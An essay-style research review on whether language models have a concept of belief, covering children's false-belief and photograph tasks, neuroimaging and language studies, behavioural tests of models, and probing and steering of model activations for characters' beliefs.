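If Perner is right that young children find beliefs difficult because beliefs are representations, they should find other representations difficult too. Zaitchik-Samet (published as Zaitchik, 1990) tested this with photographs. In one puppet show, Bert photographs a rubber duck on a bed, and Ernie then puts the duck in the bathtub. The experimenter holds up the photograph with its back to the child and asks where the duck is in the picture.

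Children found photographs no easier than beliefs. In one experiment, four-year-olds were right about beliefs 94 per cent of the time and about photographs 72 per cent of the time, even after correctly saying where the object had been when the puppet took the picture. To check that the children could follow the sequence of events, Zaitchik-Samet built a "gizmo", a tube blocked by a rod. When the child pulled the rod out, one toy dropped to the bottom and a second stayed at the top. Like the camera, the gizmo acted on one object and not the next, but it produced no representation. In the experiment comparing the two, three-year-olds were right about the gizmo 70 per cent of the time and about the photographs 25 per cent of the time.

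These results seemed to show that children acquire one general understanding of representations at around four. But Perner, Leekam and colleagues (1998), in *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, found that the two tasks were equally difficult on average, with no substantial correlation between children's performance on them, which suggests that the tasks call on different abilities.

Bert's photograph of the duck is out of date but not false, because it still correctly shows where the duck was when he took it. Maxi's belief is about where his chocolate is now, and it is wrong. A system that only marks values as outdated would treat the photograph and the belief alike.

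### Does the brain have machinery for belief?

Neuroscientists have also used photographs to study whether the brain handles beliefs separately. According to Saxe (2024), laboratories in many countries have found largely the same group of regions active when people think about thoughts. One of these regions is the temporo-parietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet.

*People thinking about thinking people* (Saxe and Kanwisher, 2003) sets two conditions for calling such a region selective. The region must respond more to stories that invite reasoning about minds than to logically similar stories that don't, and it must respond to a person's mental states, not just to their presence. In 22 of the 25 adults scanned, part of the junction was more active during false-belief stories than during stories about hidden physical processes such as rusting.

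A second experiment compared false beliefs with false photographs. In seven people who took part in both experiments, activity in the region rose by 1.6 per cent for false beliefs and 0.7 per cent for false photographs. Descriptions of people's clothes and hair produced no more activity than descriptions of objects. The region therefore met both conditions for being selective for mental states.

People took slightly longer to answer the photograph questions (2.8 seconds against 2.6). Saxe and Kanwisher took this as a sign that the false-belief stories were not simply harder. But Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta found in *False belief vs. false photographs* (2011) that photograph stories place heavy demands on working memory, and activity in the right temporo-parietal junction is known to fall as those demands rise. The photograph stories may therefore have suppressed the region's activity,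 which would produce the same difference even if the region had no special role in thinking about beliefs.

Another concern is that the right temporo-parietal junction might just direct attention. Triantafyllou, Brown and colleagues, in *Distinct regions of right temporo-parietal junction are selective for theory of mind*, found separate areas for attention and theory of mind, but this doesn't address the concern about working memory. Evidence from brain damage favours a shared mechanism for reasoning about beliefs and photographs. *Testing the domain-specificity of belief reasoning* compared 11 patients on closely matched belief and photograph tasks. Patients with a selective impairment on false beliefs also had trouble with photographs, and patients who could do one task could also do the other.

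The human evidence is therefore unsettled, and a concept of belief doesn't need its own mechanism anyway. If Perner is right, using the concept is one way of using a more general ability to understand representations. A separate mechanism would not be enough either, since a brain or a network could have one devoted to registrations rather than beliefs.

### Learning the concept from language

De Villiers thinks that children may acquire the ability to represent false beliefs from grammar. The sentence "She thought it was the butter" can be true even if its complement, the clause "it was the butter", is false. To test whether children have mastered complements, researchers tell them, for example, that a woman said a girl had a bug in her hair, but it was just a leaf. They then ask what the woman said the girl had in her hair. In a study that followed children through a year of preschool, the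 children could answer such questions before they passed false-belief tasks.

Some of the best evidence comes from people who learned language late. Deaf children whose parents don't sign are often years behind on false-belief tasks, while deaf children who sign with their parents from birth are not. In Nicaragua, adults who had learned an early, simple form of a new sign language still failed these tasks in their twenties, despite years of social life. They passed after they learned signs for mental states.

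Training children on complements often helps them understand false beliefs too, even when the sentences are about what people say rather than what they think. But some Mandarin-speaking children came to understand false beliefs without getting better at complements, so grammar is probably not the only way to learn this.

Adults may no longer need language to reason about beliefs, though it may help to build the ability. In a study by Newton and de Villiers, only 13 of 31 adults who repeated recorded speech while watching a character with a false belief correctly predicted what the character would do, compared with 29 of 35 who tapped out rhythms instead. Dungan and Saxe (2012), in *Matched False-Belief Performance During Verbal and Nonverbal Interference*, then made the rhythms as demanding as the speech, and the two groups did equally badly. Dungan and Saxe also cite a patient who had lost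 most of his grammar after a stroke but could still reason about beliefs about beliefs.

Moore (2020), in *The cultural evolution of mind-modelling*, compares talk about beliefs to number words. Our ancestors invented both, which let people think in ways they couldn't before. Sentences about beliefs, for example, let us keep track of the fact that Richard knows that Kofi doubts that Marie believes the train will leave on time. If Moore is right, a model trained on text has access to the finished invention, with far more examples than any child hears.

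Moore roughly endorses the view that children need conversation as well as grammar to acquire the concept of belief. In conversation, they see people react differently to the same claim. For example, Richard hears that the train leaves at one and picks up his bag, while Marie laughs and puts the kettle on. Children also start out able to follow what others see and want, and apes share some of these abilities. A model that learns only from text gets descriptions of such scenes without taking part in them. We don't know whether descriptions are enough, and Moore allows that there may be other ways to acquire the concept.

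De Villiers's work also affects how we interpret the sentence about Anna. "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red" closely resembles the question about the bug and the leaf, which researchers use to test grammar. A model that answers "blue" may have learned only how complements work.

### Having the concept and using it well

Apperly, Devine and Butterfill argue that concepts explain less about human mindreading than psychologists have assumed. Even Maxi's story leaves open where he will look for the chocolate. He might know that his mother usually keeps food in the green cupboard and expect her to have moved it there. We agree on the blue cupboard because we share assumptions about what such stories leave out. They think mindreading involves narrowing down the possibilities, thinking of a few plausible ones and choosing the one that other people would find most appropriate.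 We learn to do this by dealing with others.

People differ persistently in how well they reason about other minds. A meta-analysis of 76 studies that followed children over time found a correlation of 0.40 between earlier and later performance on theory-of-mind tasks. Neither language ability nor general mental control fully accounts for the differences in children. Adults also differ, even though nearly all of them have the relevant concepts, so having the concept isn't enough for using it well, though it may still be necessary.

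A language model might have a concept of belief and still do badly on a hard story because it fills in the wrong background. It might also do well because it has learned from text what readers usually expect, regardless of what it represents about the character. Overall scores can't distinguish these cases. A better test uses pairs of equally difficult stories on which a concept of belief and a simpler substitute predict different answers.

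### Contrasts that separate belief from its substitutes

Each story below separates belief from one simpler alternative.

| What the model might track | Story | Answer based on Anna's belief | Answer based on the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Anna did | Anna puts a key in the drawer and leaves. Ben moves it to a tin and texts her to say so. | She will look in the tin. | She will look in the drawer, where she put it. |
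| Where Anna will go | Anna wrongly thinks there is a spider in the drawer, and she is afraid of spiders. | She will avoid the drawer. | She will go to the drawer. |
| Whether Anna has seen the key | Anna and Carl see the key in the drawer. Only Carl sees Ben move it to the tin. | Anna will look in the drawer and Carl in the tin. | Nothing distinguishes them, as both have seen the key. |
| Which value is out of date | The key has always been in the tin. Ben lies to Anna that it is in the drawer. | She will look in the drawer. | There is no old location to give her. |
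| What an old record shows | A photograph shows the key in the drawer, and Anna thinks it is there. Ben moves it to the tin and tells her. | Her belief changes, but the photograph still shows the drawer. | Both keep the old location. |
| Where Anna last encountered something | Anna has just seen her neighbour, Mr Hale, in the bakery. She is looking for the novelist Quill and doesn't know that he is Mr Hale. | She will keep looking for Quill. | She will go back to the bakery for Quill. |

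The last story needs an extra check when it is given to a language model. A model that had only stored "Mr Hale" next to "bakery" would also answer that Anna keeps looking for Quill, because it never connected the two names. The experimenter should therefore ask the model whether Quill is in the bakery, and whether someone standing next to Mr Hale is standing next to Quill. A model that answers yes to both, and still answers that Anna will look for Quill elsewhere, treats her belief differently from an ordinary relation between a person and an object.

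The spider story and the identity story also rule out more than the other four. A system that counted being told something as a kind of encounter could answer correctly about Anna in those four using registrations alone. But Butterfill and Apperly note that registrations can't involve things that never existed, so the system couldn't use them for the spider Anna imagines. In the identity story, the same system would wrongly predict that Anna goes back to the bakery.

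## What does behaviour show about how flexibly models use others' beliefs?

Researchers began by giving language models the tests that psychologists had written for children. In February 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5, then a leading model from OpenAI, did about as well on them as nine-year-olds. In one story, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 put the probability that Sam believed the bag was full of chocolate at 99 per cent.

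Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to the same stories. GPT-3.5 still gave chocolate a 95 per cent probability when the bag was transparent, and 98 per cent when Sam couldn't read. In another story, Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box while John is out. The model gave a 99 per cent probability that Mark, who had moved the cat himself, thought it was in the basket. In the transparent-bag story, an accidental double space changed the model's answer about which food Sam would be delighted to find.

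Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a good average. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, we conclude that it probably memorised the small ones, not that it has mastered 99 per cent of multiplication.

The next models did better. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and beat them on tests of irony. But Keller and Eisenmann point out that the test items had probably been in its training data. *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation* (Soubki and Rambow, 2025) surveyed 16 such studies and found that fewer than half had checked for patterns that only a machine could exploit. None of the studies that did check found models outperforming people. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) adds that researchers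 disagree about what they are trying to measure, so new models and benchmarks won't settle the dispute.

### How much comes from patterns in text?

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. They used 192 passages that an earlier study had written from scratch, which makes memorisation less likely. In one, David stores some wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. The passages varied in four ways:

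- David either watches Marta move the wine or is out at the time.
- The last sentence begins either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the".
- Either the garage or the fridge comes first in the text.
- Either the garage or the fridge comes last.

For each passage, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two places:

$$\text{log odds} = \log \frac{P(\text{garage})}{P(\text{fridge})}.$$

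This number should be positive if David was out and negative if he was watching. In 14 of the 41 models, it depended reliably on what David had seen. The models' average accuracy was 56.4 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best models reached 74.5 per cent, and 613 people, who each read one passage, reached 82.7 per cent. A tenfold increase in a model's size was associated with a gain of about eight percentage points in accuracy.

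The study also tested how much of people's performance could come from the statistics of language. For all 41 models, knowing whether David was present helped predict people's answers even after accounting for the model's probabilities, so those probabilities did not capture everything that matters. The best model's probabilities accounted for about a quarter of the variation in people's answers from passage to passage. These were fairly small models, though, and the result may not hold for the strongest ones.

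Both people and models were more likely to choose the garage when the sentence contained "thinks", whether or not David had seen the move. Trott and colleagues suggest that "David thinks the wine is in the garage" weakly implies that it isn't there, since a speaker who knew it was would usually say so. The size of the effect in people was in the middle of the range for the models, so patterns in text could fully explain the effect in people. A model can therefore get a false-belief question right partly because the question contains "thinks".

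In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) gave the same passages to two families of models at many points during training. The Pythia models, trained on about 300 billion tokens, stayed at chance at every size. The two larger Olmo 2 models, trained on four to five trillion tokens, improved only late in training. The table shows the accuracy of the largest Olmo 2 model, 13B, averaged over its training.

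| | David was out | David was watching |
|---|---|---|
| "David thinks the wine is in the" | 67.5% | 50.3% |
| "David goes to get the wine from the" | 29.5% | 78.1% |

When the sentence didn't include "thinks", the model mostly relied on the wine's real location. When it did, the model leaned towards the old location, which made its answers more accurate if David was out when the wine was moved, but less accurate if he was watching. Later training to follow instructions improved its answers in the hardest case, where David was out and the sentence didn't mention thinking.

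Rivière and colleagues then asked about Marta, who moved the wine and so knows it is in the fridge whether or not David was out. At the end of the main stage of training, Olmo 2 13B still gave the garage a higher probability than the fridge after "Marta thinks", and it favoured the garage more strongly when David had been out. GPT-3.5 had made the same mistake about Mark and the cat three years earlier.

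The model could report where the wine was at the start and at the end, and that Marta had moved it. But when asked who had originally put it in the garage, it tended to name Marta instead of David. To work out David's belief from what he did and saw, a model would probably need to keep track of who did what. This model seems to associate the old location with the story more than with either person, and its correct answers about David seem to come from several partly separate habits. In Evans's terms, it lacks an ability to represent beliefs that it can apply to both David and Marta.

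### Predicting what someone will do and acting on the prediction

Wimmer and Perner's children could use a character's false belief to work out how to deceive a rival. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most tests of language models leave out this step. They distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's behaviour to them. We assume that the two go together in people. Van Duijn and colleagues call the difference between the two in language models a gap between knowing and doing.

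To measure the functional kind, Riemer and colleagues use regret, the number of points a player loses by not playing as well as possible against a particular partner. If $r_t^*$ is the best player's score in round $t$ and $r_t$ is the model's, then

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^* - r_t).$$

In one experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner who always made the same move. They scored one point for a win and minus one for a loss. If the partner always plays rock, the best strategy is to play paper every round, which scores 1 per round. Choosing at random averages zero, so its regret, the shortfall from the best possible score, is 1 per round.

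Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted the partner's next move correctly 96.8 per cent of the time. If it had acted on its predictions, its regret would have been 0.05 per round. Its actual regret was 0.97, about the same as if it had chosen at random. A newer model, Llama 3 70B, still had a regret of 0.24 when it was told exactly what the partner would do next, compared with 0.08 for a simple program that had to learn the partner's habits from scratch.

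This experiment is only a limited test of theory of mind, because the partner has no false beliefs and one can predict its moves without attributing any beliefs to it. Llama 3 also did better in this game when the researchers removed the payoff table from its instructions, so some of its difficulty came from long prompts and scoring rules. The experiment does show that a model's correct answer about what someone will do can have almost no influence on what the model does next.

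A model can also choose its own moves well while predicting its partner's poorly. A version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step before it answers, had a regret of only 0.07 but predicted the partner's move correctly just 64 per cent of the time. If we had tested only its predictions, we would have underestimated how well it played. However, it did much worse against partners who changed their moves in response to its own.

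### Giving the model the beliefs

Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, tested whether a model can act on beliefs that someone else has already worked out. They ran 200 simulations with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in November 2024. In one, a speaker asks, "Can you open the window?", but the handle is broken. If only the listener knows this, the listener should explain the problem. If the speaker also knows, and the listener is aware of that, the speaker is probably asking whether the window will open despite the handle. The model chose the listener's action from four options.

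The model often chose wrongly, and it did no better when the simulation spelled out what each character believed about the other's beliefs. But the task also requires the model to interpret indirect requests and irony, so the errors may not have been about beliefs. And because the model was small and dates from 2024, its results are weak evidence of what language models in general can do.

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested 28 models released since May 2024, comparing their answers with their actions in the same situations. The model plays a game in which players come and go while others move objects between containers. At the end, one player names what is in a container and earns a point for the team if the answer is right. Before that, the model can tell or ask a player something, which loses half a point, or pass without losing any. The model should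 tell its teammate about a change they missed, but pass if the teammate already has the right belief. A search of 4.6 trillion tokens of public training data found almost none of the game's distinctive phrases.

The table gives average scores for some of the more capable models when they had to respond without writing out any reasoning. The first two columns cover seven models and the last covers six of them. For actions, a model that always made the same choice would score 50 per cent.

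| What the model must keep track of | Right action | Right action when the prompt lists who knows what | Right answer to a direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it knows the contents itself | 53.2% | 91.9% | 61.5% |
| Whether its teammate knows them | 89.3% | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| Whether its teammate's belief is true or false | 64.3% | 97.4% | 99.7% (naming the false belief) |

The last row shows most clearly the gap between identifying a teammate's belief and using it to make a decision. These models could almost always name the object that their teammate wrongly believed was in the container, but most were not much better than chance at deciding whether to speak up. Their usual mistake was telling the teammate something the teammate already knew. The same models nearly always chose well once the prompt listed everyone's beliefs, so they understood the rules and the payoffs. GPT-5.2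 was an exception, choosing correctly 98.3 per cent of the time even without the list. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 per cent.

These results also help explain the broken window. Ackerman found that GPT-4o-mini named the teammate's false belief only 16 per cent of the time, and that listing everyone's beliefs barely improved its choices. GPT-4o-mini lacked the ability to act on a stated belief, which seems to come with general capability.

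In the game, a player who leaves a room while others stay behind should ask its teammate about the contents, since they may have changed. Without written reasoning, no model did much better than chance at recognising its own ignorance in this situation. The models mostly did recognise when their teammate was out of date. Evans's condition would require a model that can think this of its teammate to be able to think it of itself. But the text describes the change that the teammate missed, while the model has to infer from the rules that it might have missed one itself. The ten people who played the game had no special difficulty making this inference.

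When the models could reason in writing first, the best were nearly perfect at tracking others, and some matched people at tracking themselves. They typically wrote out who had seen what before choosing an action, which gave them the list that had helped in the other condition. Some also used an opponent's belief to decide whether a lie was worth half a point. Using the same information for a second purpose counts towards having a concept on Allen and Hauser's account. Because the success depends partly on written notes, it is weaker evidence of what the model can represent in its activations alone.

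Ackerman also added events to the stories. When models answered without reasoning, extra events that changed nobody's beliefs had no consistent effect on their accuracy, but extra changes in what a player believed lowered it. If the models were only confused by longer stories, both kinds of addition should have lowered their accuracy.

### Newer models and what a high score means

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 251 people with 2,099 runs of language models, collected between August and October 2025. In one game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to what the employee seemed likely to do, so to do well, players had to anticipate to some extent how their choices would affect it. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did.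 In a version of rock, paper, scissors with opponents of varying sophistication, GPT-5 adjusted to each opponent and outperformed people.

Older models scored much higher when they had to predict the employer's choice before making their own. GPT-4.1 went from 18.5 points a round to 27.8, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 14.2 to 22.4. But Gemini's predictions were worse than chance, so it can't have earned more by predicting the employer correctly. Groups that changed their choices more often also tended to earn more, so the extra step may have helped Gemini just by making it vary its choices more. A high payoff alone is therefore weak evidence that a player has understood its opponent.

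None of these studies tested the models released in the second half of 2026. The low scores from 2023 and 2024 are weak evidence about those models. The trend suggests that they would do better, but a good score would still be hard to interpret.

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter standard than accuracy. To meet it, a system must have a coherent model of how mental states cause behaviour, which applies across domains and gives consistent answers, whether or not it resembles the human one. They conclude that GPT-4o, another OpenAI model from 2024, does not meet this standard. This is closer to a test for a concept, because it depends on how a system's answers fit together.

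### Should we start from behaviour or from the mechanism?

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that researchers shouldn't start by looking inside a model. Researchers typically find a candidate internal state, check it against a list of features that beliefs have, and, if it matches, conclude that the model has a belief. Friedman and Duede argue that this doesn't rule out enough alternatives.

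Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A defence lawyer can treat a client's innocence as settled for a trial without believing in it. Inside a model, both states might affect the output, occur in many domains and fit with other states, so a probe could easily mistake one for the other. To distinguish them, we would have to change the evidence and the practical stakes and see what the system does, because acceptance varies with the stakes, while belief is supposed to follow the evidence.

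They compare this with an argument that Krakauer and colleagues made about neuroscience in 2017. We have to notice that birds fly by flapping their wings before we can ask what feathers contribute to flight. Similarly, researchers had to watch electric fish hunt to learn what kind of signal to use, and only then found that the fish have a mechanism for filtering signals from prey.

Friedman and Duede therefore recommend varying a model's instructions, prompts, tools and conversation history, and using "severe" tests, which a system without the ability would almost certainly fail. They accept that success in one setting may not carry over to another. They don't dismiss interpretability, but they doubt that it provides the largest part of the answer.

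They mostly discuss models' own beliefs, desires and intentions, but their argument also applies to what models represent about others. A probe for David's belief trained only on sentences with "David thinks" might have picked up the effect of the verb and little about David. We know to check for this because researchers varied the last sentence and compared the answers.

The opposing argument is that behaviour can never separate a concept from a good enough shortcut. Ullman expected later models to pass the altered stories, but argued that this wouldn't prove they had theory of mind. How we interpret behaviour depends on what we think produced it. For example, it would be rude to ignore a person who said "have a nice day", but we can ignore a recording that says it whenever a sensor detects someone. Publishing more test stories makes the problem worse, because developers can train on them.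 A model might eventually learn from so many kinds of story that it passes every ordinary test without ever reasoning about beliefs.

Ullman is right that success on a task doesn't show which mechanism produced it. Even GPT-5.2's score of 98.3 per cent could come from several narrow skills that happen to cover the game. Consistency tests can rule out some combinations of these skills, but any finite set of answers will fit more than one mechanism.

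Friedman and Duede are right that we have to use behaviour to work out what to look for. Behaviour can also be strong evidence that a model lacks a proposed ability, if the experiment has controls. For example, a wrong action in the container game could have meant that a model didn't understand the rules, but listing everyone's beliefs ruled that out for the stronger models.

Olmo 2's answers show that it gets Marta's belief wrong, but there are at least two possible reasons. The model may never represent that Marta knows where the wine is, or it may represent this correctly but the word "thinks" then overrides it. Both would produce the same wrong answer, so we could only tell which is true by changing the model's activations.

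## Can others' beliefs be read from a model's activations, and does the model use them?

A model can answer wrongly about what a character believes even when its activations contain information about the right answer. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) found this in Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. When the model had to choose between two descriptions of a character's false belief, it chose correctly 33 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. But probes trained on some of its attention heads correctly identified the character's belief more than three-quarters of the time.

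### Reading Noor's belief

Zhu and colleagues took their stories from BigToM, a collection that other researchers built from templates. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk, which Noor sees in one version but not in the other. Zhu and colleagues ended each version with a statement about what is in the pitcher, and gave the text to the model without asking it anything.

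| Statement after the story | Did Noor see the swap? | Is the statement true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pitcher contains almond milk. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The pitcher contains almond milk. | No | Yes | No |
| The pitcher contains oat milk. | Yes | No | No |
| The pitcher contains oat milk. | No | No | Yes |

They recorded the activations of every attention head at the last token, and trained two separate probes on each head. One predicted whether the statement was true, and the other whether Noor believed it. Both were logistic regressions, which multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and convert the sum into a probability:

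$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b).$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are numbers set in training, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Many heads carried information about whether the statement was true, and the best probe for this was right 97.8 per cent of the time. Probes for Noor's belief did no better than guessing on most heads, and the best was right 78.3 per cent of the time. The ten best heads for her belief were all in one layer.

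The table helps explain the difference. Noor believes one of the two true statements and one of the two false ones, so knowing whether a statement is true doesn't reveal whether she believes it. Knowing whether she saw the swap doesn't help on its own either. A probe has to combine the two facts. If a head stored them separately, a linear probe could get at most three of the four rows right, or 75 per cent.

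Zhu and colleagues' ten best heads all beat a baseline of 75 per cent by a small but statistically significant margin. This suggests that the model had already partly combined the two facts. Non-linear probes did better overall, but they can combine the facts on their own, so their success is weaker evidence that the model had combined them.

### Changing the answers

To find out whether the model uses this information, Zhu and colleagues steered the 16 most informative heads while it answered questions about the characters. They changed each head's activations from $x$ to

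$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma_\theta\,\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the chosen direction, $\sigma_\theta$ is how much the activations normally vary along it, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. They did the same with a second model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about what the character believes. "Both" is the percentage of stories for which the model was right about both versions.

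| Direction of the push | Mistral: true belief | Mistral: false belief | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: true belief | DeepSeek: false belief | DeepSeek: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Towards "the character believes this" | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Away from "this is true" | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| Towards "the character believes this, but it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

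The direction that the probe used to read the character's belief made almost no difference to Mistral's answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that much stronger information about what is true may have masked its effect. The last direction, from a probe trained to predict both labels at once, doubled Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs.

DeepSeek also got better at false beliefs when steered in this direction, but it got worse at true ones, and the share of stories it got right in both versions hardly changed. That share should have risen if steering had made DeepSeek better at taking into account what the character saw. Steering seems instead to have made it favour the outdated answer, whether or not the character still believed it.

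Mistral's improvement is more impressive, but it could have a similar explanation. Mistral may already have distinguished the two versions to some extent but given the answer that matched the facts too often. Making the outdated answer more likely in both versions would then correct many of its mistakes about false beliefs and cause only a few new ones. If so, the model did have usable information about the character's belief, and steering only changed how much that information affected its answers.

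Some of the original mistakes also had little to do with beliefs. In one story, a cat crushes Juan's tomatoes without his noticing. Before steering, Mistral correctly wrote that Juan believed the tomatoes were ripe and perfect, but labeled this with the letter of the other answer. Steering corrected the letter. At least three of the 33 answers that steering corrected had this kind of mistake.

Zhu and colleagues then applied the direction they had found with belief questions to two other tasks. Mistral's accuracy at predicting what a character with a false belief would do rose from 30 to 40 per cent. Its accuracy at inferring a character's false belief from their actions rose from 22 to 38 per cent, but its accuracy at inferring true beliefs fell from 91 to 73 per cent. In a differently written set of stories, the direction also raised accuracy on false beliefs from 63.8 to 71 per cent. Mistral's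 score on a test of general knowledge stayed the same.

These results are some evidence that the model uses one internal state for several purposes, which is one of the tests for a concept. But the outdated answer is correct in most false-belief stories, so a general preference for outdated answers could also transfer between tasks.

### Model size, later training and irrelevant words

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, used the same kind of story to study 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They trained their probes on the residual stream instead of individual attention heads.

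Even in the smallest model, a probe classified statements as true or false with 95 per cent accuracy. The character's belief became readable only in the middle layers, and was easier to read in larger models. The best probe for belief was about 80 per cent accurate in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 but only about 60 per cent accurate in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, perhaps because Llama-2 had been trained on almost seven times as much text. Training the models further to follow instructions improved the probes' accuracy by up to 29 per cent in the smallest Llama-2, but made little difference in the largest.

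Larger models have more activations, which give a probe more chances to fit accidental patterns. Bortoletto and colleagues checked for this in two ways. First, they shuffled the labels so that there was nothing real to learn, and the probes' accuracy dropped to chance. Then they kept only the few directions along which the activations varied most, and the probes usually stayed almost as accurate.

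They conclude that the probes read structured representations of belief and not spurious correlations. The checks show that the probes weren't just memorising their training examples. But shuffling the labels removes their connection both with Noor's belief and with anything correlated with it, so a probe that read only which milk she last saw in the pitcher would pass both checks.

Bortoletto and colleagues also tested whether small changes to the text affected the probes. They added ten random tokens before the statement about the pitcher, or a second statement from an unrelated story. Neither addition changes what Noor believes, but both generally made the probes for her belief less accurate. The probes for truth stayed at least about 95 per cent accurate. The additions therefore didn't disrupt the activations as a whole, though information that is barely readable may be easier to disrupt.

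Specifying that the statement was about the end of the story didn't help either, although the researchers had expected it to. The only change that helped was saying outright that Noor believed the pitcher contained oat milk before the swap. The models' information about her belief was therefore clearest when the text mentioned a belief, but a concept of belief should depend less on wording.

In a final experiment, Bortoletto and colleagues steered the models without using probes. They recorded the activations for each story followed by a right answer, $a(s, r)$, and by a wrong one, $a(s, w)$, and averaged the differences over $n$ stories:

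$$v = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{s} \left[a(s, r) - a(s, w)\right].$$

They then added a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model answered. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, this raised the share of stories with both versions answered correctly from 78 to 95 per cent. When the model had to infer a belief from an action, adding the same vector raised this share from 32 to 83 per cent. Unlike DeepSeek's result, these improvements can't come just from trading one kind of error for the other.

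But a vector made by subtracting wrong answers from right ones might improve the model's answers in general. Bortoletto and colleagues also tested it on stories in which nothing relevant changes, such as one where a musician starts to play instead of the coworker making the swap. Noor's belief can't become outdated in such a story, yet the vector improved every model's results. They take this as a sign that the vector doesn't harm other abilities. The result also suggests that some of the benefit didn't come from distinguishing belief from reality.

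### Asking a second copy of the model

A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect. *CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) instead uses a second copy of the model to interpret the first copy's activations. The first copy processes a dialogue, such as a negotiation over food, water and firewood. The researchers then insert its activations from one layer into the second copy and ask the second copy what each speaker believes, wants or intends.

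With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the second copy did best when it received activations from the first few layers. For example, it was right about the first negotiator's beliefs 25 per cent of the time with activations from layer 2, but only 9 per cent with those from layer 24. Li and colleagues conclude that models encode mental states mainly in their early layers.

A different explanation is that the second copy infers the mental states itself. Activations from the earliest layers contain little more than the words of the dialogue, but the second copy can use all its own layers to interpret them. It scored 24 per cent with activations from layer 0, where the first copy had done hardly any processing, compared with 20 per cent for the unmodified model. This explanation also fits better with Bortoletto and colleagues' finding that characters' beliefs become readable only in the middle layers. The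 poor results with later layers may mean only that the second copy can't use activations that are already close to a prediction of the next word.

Li and colleagues then trained the first copy's early layers so that the second copy would answer correctly. Human judges scored the reasoning about mental states in the trained model's negotiation replies at 0.485 out of 1, up from 0.165 before training. So training a model's activations to carry better information about what people think and want can improve its replies to them. But the training used correct answers about the speakers, so it may have added information the original model lacked.

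### Why a successful probe may show little

The second copy is an extreme case of the problem with powerful probes, which can compute things that the model itself doesn't. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* illustrates this with Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes predicted from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But the moves determine the state of the board. If a probe could recover the moves from the activations and had learned the rules during its own training, it could compute the board even if Othello-GPT had no representation of it.

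The words of Noor's story largely determine her belief in the same way, so a probe might work out the belief itself rather than find it in the model's activations. Researchers mostly use simple probes to reduce this risk. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares this to a scavenger hunt. If a small child can follow the clues, you probably can too, but a clever friend's success is weaker evidence that you can. For Othello-GPT, interventions gave more direct evidence that the model uses the information. When researchers changed the activations for one square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

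Even a simple probe can pick up the wrong property. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) discuss probes meant to detect whether a model believed a statement. The probes were trained on data without negations and worked well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". Accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent once the researchers included statements such as "Penguins cannot fly", and it stayed that low even when they trained the probes on some negated sentences. The probes seem to have detected something that correlated with truth in the original statements, rather than truth itself.

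More data helps only up to a point. To train a probe, researchers need statements whose truth is beyond dispute, and such statements also tend to be widely believed and easy to check online. Researchers have tried to avoid the need for labels by looking for a direction that assigns consistent probabilities to a statement and its negation. But many other properties pass this test too. For any property $P$ of a statement $x$, the laws of probability guarantee that

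$$\Pr(x \text{ is true and has } P) + \Pr(x \text{ is false or lacks } P) = 1.$$

A direction for "true and widely believed" could therefore be just as consistent as a direction for "true".

Yetman replies that not all correlations are spurious. Cells in an early visual area respond most directly to patterns of light on the retina, but the brain still uses their activity as information about objects. Similarly, a state that most directly tracks something correlated with truth still carries information about truth.

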